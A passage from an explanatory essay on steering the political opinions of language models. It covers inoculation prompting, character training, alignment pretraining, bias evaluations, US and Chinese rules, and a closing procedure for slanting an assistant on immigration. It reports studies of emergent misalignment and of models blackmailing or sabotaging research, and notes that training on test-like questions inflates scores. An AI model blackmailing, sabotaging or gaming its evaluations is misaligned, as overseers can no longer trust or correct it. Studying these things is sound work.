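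The probable reason is the SFT loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. If the prompt raises that probability from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so there is much less left to train into the weights.

The researchers then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. The prompt removed almost all of the broad misbehaviour, and the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt that mentioned only "evil" worked less well than one that mentioned malice. In a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt's effect on the model before training predicts how well it will work, so developers can compare prompts without training a model with each one.

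The trait doesn't disappear completely. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other system prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that even a prompt that negates the inoculation prompt can bring it back. They also list drawbacks reported in earlier work. The method can suppress traits the developer wanted, and it is unreliable if the model can't or won't show the unwanted trait on request.

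Their alternative is to train a LoRA add-on on the unwanted trait alone, attach it to the model during the main training, and remove it afterwards. In one test, models trained this way on only enciphered French learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not stop models from learning the cipher. Across nine setups, the add-ons gave the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were.

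Developers could train GPT-4.1 on the economics answers that made it more conservative about crime, but add an inoculation prompt such as "You hold conservative views on everything except economics". The model should still learn the economic views and be less likely to become conservative on other topics. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments tried to separate one political opinion from the rest, and opinions that usually go together are probably harder to separate than Spanish and capital letters.

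### Teaching reasons and character

A developer can also choose the broader lesson a model learns, instead of blocking it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama base model, each on a different set of documents about the principles the model should follow. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to valuing affordable things, and the other attributed it to valuing American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

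The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. So the documents largely determined how training on the cheese data changed each copy's other opinions, including political ones. A developer who wants a model to oppose immigration might likewise write documents that base the stance on a housing shortage, which has fewer implications for abortion or policing than a general conservative outlook does.

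Including reasons in the training answers also matters. Anthropic tested this on scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or sabotage research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the model's ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour on a broader assessment.

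Training directly on scenarios like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate tests. The same could easily happen with politics if a company trained its model on questions resembling its own neutrality test.

Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training. Claude also uses the document to write training data, according to *Claude's new constitution*. Companies don't publish their full method, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. They used DPO to teach each character to three small models, then had each model write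 about itself and talk to itself, and trained it on the resulting text.

It was harder to make the models drop trained characters than prompted ones. In one test, the original Llama model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model gave the second. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the second answer. It scored 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 after DPO alone.

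The training had mixed effects on skill, although Maiya and colleagues say it caused little or no loss except in the malicious character. When Qwen was trained on a character devoted to human flourishing, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, while its score on another test rose by more than ten points. None of the 11 characters had a political party or a position on taxes, so the study is better evidence that training can give a model a lasting manner than a particular opinion.

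### Changing the corpus

Pretraining is the earliest and most expensive stage at which developers can intervene. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. On questions that offered a good and a bad action, the base model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Filtering out existing text about AI reduced the rate only to 31%. After identical post-training and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were still 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

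Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the method lowered scores on general skill tests by up to four points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and repeating the method that way would take far less compute.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same data. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents and then gave it reasoning training. The documents made the expected difference on questions close to their content. But in realistic chats and tasks, a model trained on stories of well-behaved AI did about as well as one trained on stories of badly behaved AI. OpenAI used fewer documents and no safety training, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of similar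 documents survived reinforcement learning.

These studies are about how AI systems act. The best evidence on political opinions is still the experiment with Chinese state-scripted news, whose effect survived post-training. It suggests that late changes to the corpus can shape a model's opinion, but not that developers can limit the effect to one topic.

### Even-handedness instead of a side

The large developers mostly say they want their chatbots to take no side, which is also a choice about opinions. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that training a model towards "middle" views still trains it towards a single view of the world, and that training it to deny having opinions makes it seem more objective than it is (quoted in Willison, 2024).

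By late 2025, Anthropic wanted Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). The company uses reinforcement learning to reward certain traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal (quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*).

Anthropic's test uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens US healthcare and another to argue that it weakens it. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses to each pair for even-handedness, for acknowledging opposing views and for refusals. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the even-handedness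 scores in November 2025 were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

OpenAI looks for specific faults instead. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and describes a test of about 500 neutral and emotionally charged prompts on 100 topics. The test checks whether the model presents political opinions as its own, covers only one side, amplifies the user's emotion, dismisses the user's view, or refuses without good reason. MediaPost reports that the problems were usually the first three and appeared mainly with charged prompts.

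Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports a 30% reduction in bias from earlier models as the main result. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. That percentage covers all answers, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

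Critics can fairly object that a company grading its own models also decides what counts as neutral, since it picks the questions, the faults that matter and the judge. However, Anthropic published its questions and placed two competitors above its own models, which doesn't fit well with the cruder charge that companies rig the test in their own favour. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also reports that GPT-5's grades for even-handedness correlated with Claude's at 0.86.

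The choice of definition still matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them was neutral and pleasant but didn't do what the user had asked. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay out of politics might agree with GPT-5 and so give Llama 4 a higher score.

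The Washington Post's test and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* both found newer OpenAI or Anthropic models much less balanced than the companies' scores suggest. The models and questions were different, so these results don't refute the companies' scores, but they do show that "95% even-handed" describes a model's performance on one test rather than a general property of the model.

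### What governments ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality" (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). It doesn't restrict what companies offer the public. The order's definition of neutrality is not itself neutral, because it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias.

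The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed rules in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They are milder in tone. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order, and that national security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages compliance.

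Vendors have to show that their models follow the two principles. According to CDO Magazine, they can do this with summaries of their training, evaluation scores and ways for users to give feedback, and OMB tells agencies not to ask for sensitive technical data such as the weights. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should change existing contracts where practicable, MeriTalk reports. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force from that date. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny.

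China's rules are more specific and reach further into training. A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025 and covers services offered to the public. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or content that harms the national image. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Article 4 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI also makes these values a legal criterion.

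Under the standard, developers must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards shouldn't count. Developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

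The standard also limits refusals. Developers need at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs and history. A model that avoids every sensitive subject would fail. Alibaba, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped to draft the standard. It came after the Qwen and Yi models that Bladon and Bent compared on their attitudes to China, so it can't explain those results, but it gives Chinese developers a reason to train newer models towards similar opinions.

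### Can a developer comply, and can anyone check?

China's 90% rule is the easiest of these demands to check, because the standard lists the risks and sets a number. But the standard requires only 50 questions for each of the main political risks, so a model that failed all 50 on separatism and passed everything else would score 97.5% on a bank of 2,000. Officials must also still decide what harms the national image.

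The US principles don't include an agreed measure, so a vendor can choose a favourable test. Small differences on such tests mean little. If Anthropic's 1,350 pairs were independent, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But each topic has nine pairs, and if a model always did equally well on all nine, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The gap between Claude's 95% and Gemini's 97% could then easily be due to chance.

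Spread makes checking much more expensive, since a vendor that adjusts one opinion may shift others. Suppose a control model opposes a carbon tax in a share p of its answers, and an auditor wants to detect a change of size δ in the adjusted model. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, the number of independent answers needed from each model is roughly

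$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For p = 35% and a change of five points, the auditor needs about 1,400 answers from each model on one topic. Testing ten topics this way would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the auditor would also need a stricter threshold or a second round of tests. A government or a large company could afford this, but it is a lot to expect from every agency that buys a chatbot.

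The result would apply only to the version and settings tested. Grok gave very different answers when researchers changed its system prompt or switched off its search. An agency may use its own prompt and documents, and a vendor's score for the model without them is weak evidence of how it would answer with them.

The two governments' demands can also conflict. If a model accurately answers whether China is an autocracy, the US government could consider the answer truth-seeking, while the Chinese government could consider it harmful to China's national image. A company could sell a different version in each country, but it would be hard to satisfy both governments with the same weights and instructions.

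A developer can probably meet a narrow demand, such as presenting both sides of a list of named issues, and an outsider with access to the finished product can check it. If the demand is for general neutrality, a vendor can't prove compliance, and a government can't easily prove a violation, unless they agree on which questions to ask and where the midpoint lies.

### A procedure for changing one opinion

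The following procedure is an inference from the studies discussed so far, not an established method. Suppose a political party wants an assistant that argues for lower immigration but otherwise behaves like the original model.

1. Measure the original model first. Ask about immigration in many wordings, with as many statements for restriction as against, and collect open answers as well as forced choices. Measure at least ten other political topics, along with safety and skill. Set the largest acceptable change for each before training, and keep some of the questions away from the team that writes the training data.

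2. Try a system prompt. If it produces the stance reliably enough, there may be no need to train at all. Otherwise, put five draft training examples in the prompt and ask about other topics. A shift on taxes or abortion is a warning that the examples imply a broader outlook. The absence of a shift proves little, since the same preview missed the spread from right-leaning economics.

3. Write varied, factually accurate answers in the assistant's normal voice, with reasons that apply to immigration and little else. Mix in unrelated examples. Train a control model on balanced answers to the same questions, and repeat both runs with at least three random seeds. Save checkpoints and use the earliest one that reaches the target. If the slant spreads anyway, try an inoculation prompt and check that the immigration stance survives it.

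4. Compare the slanted model with the control on every topic left out of training. Look at individual topics as well as the average, because shifts to the left and right can cancel out. Check for extreme answers separately, using open questions about groups that both the far right and the far left attack.

5. Run more than one safety test, since Tang and colleagues found that such tests can disagree about the same model. Include deception, harmful advice and delusional users, and write some of the prompts to resemble the training data. Test maths and general knowledge too, but don't treat a good score there as evidence of safety.

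6. Argue with both models over several turns, and ask the slanted one to apply its stance in a new task, such as drafting a party platform. Then give copies of both models whatever training they are due to receive next and repeat the tests. If the stance fades, add some of the original examples to the later training and test for spread again.

If the model fails on an untrained topic, it is safer to change the original training data and start again from the original model than to train it on the questions it failed. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on those questions could improve the score without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The final check should use the questions held back in the first step and the party's real system prompt, with web search switched on if voters will have it.
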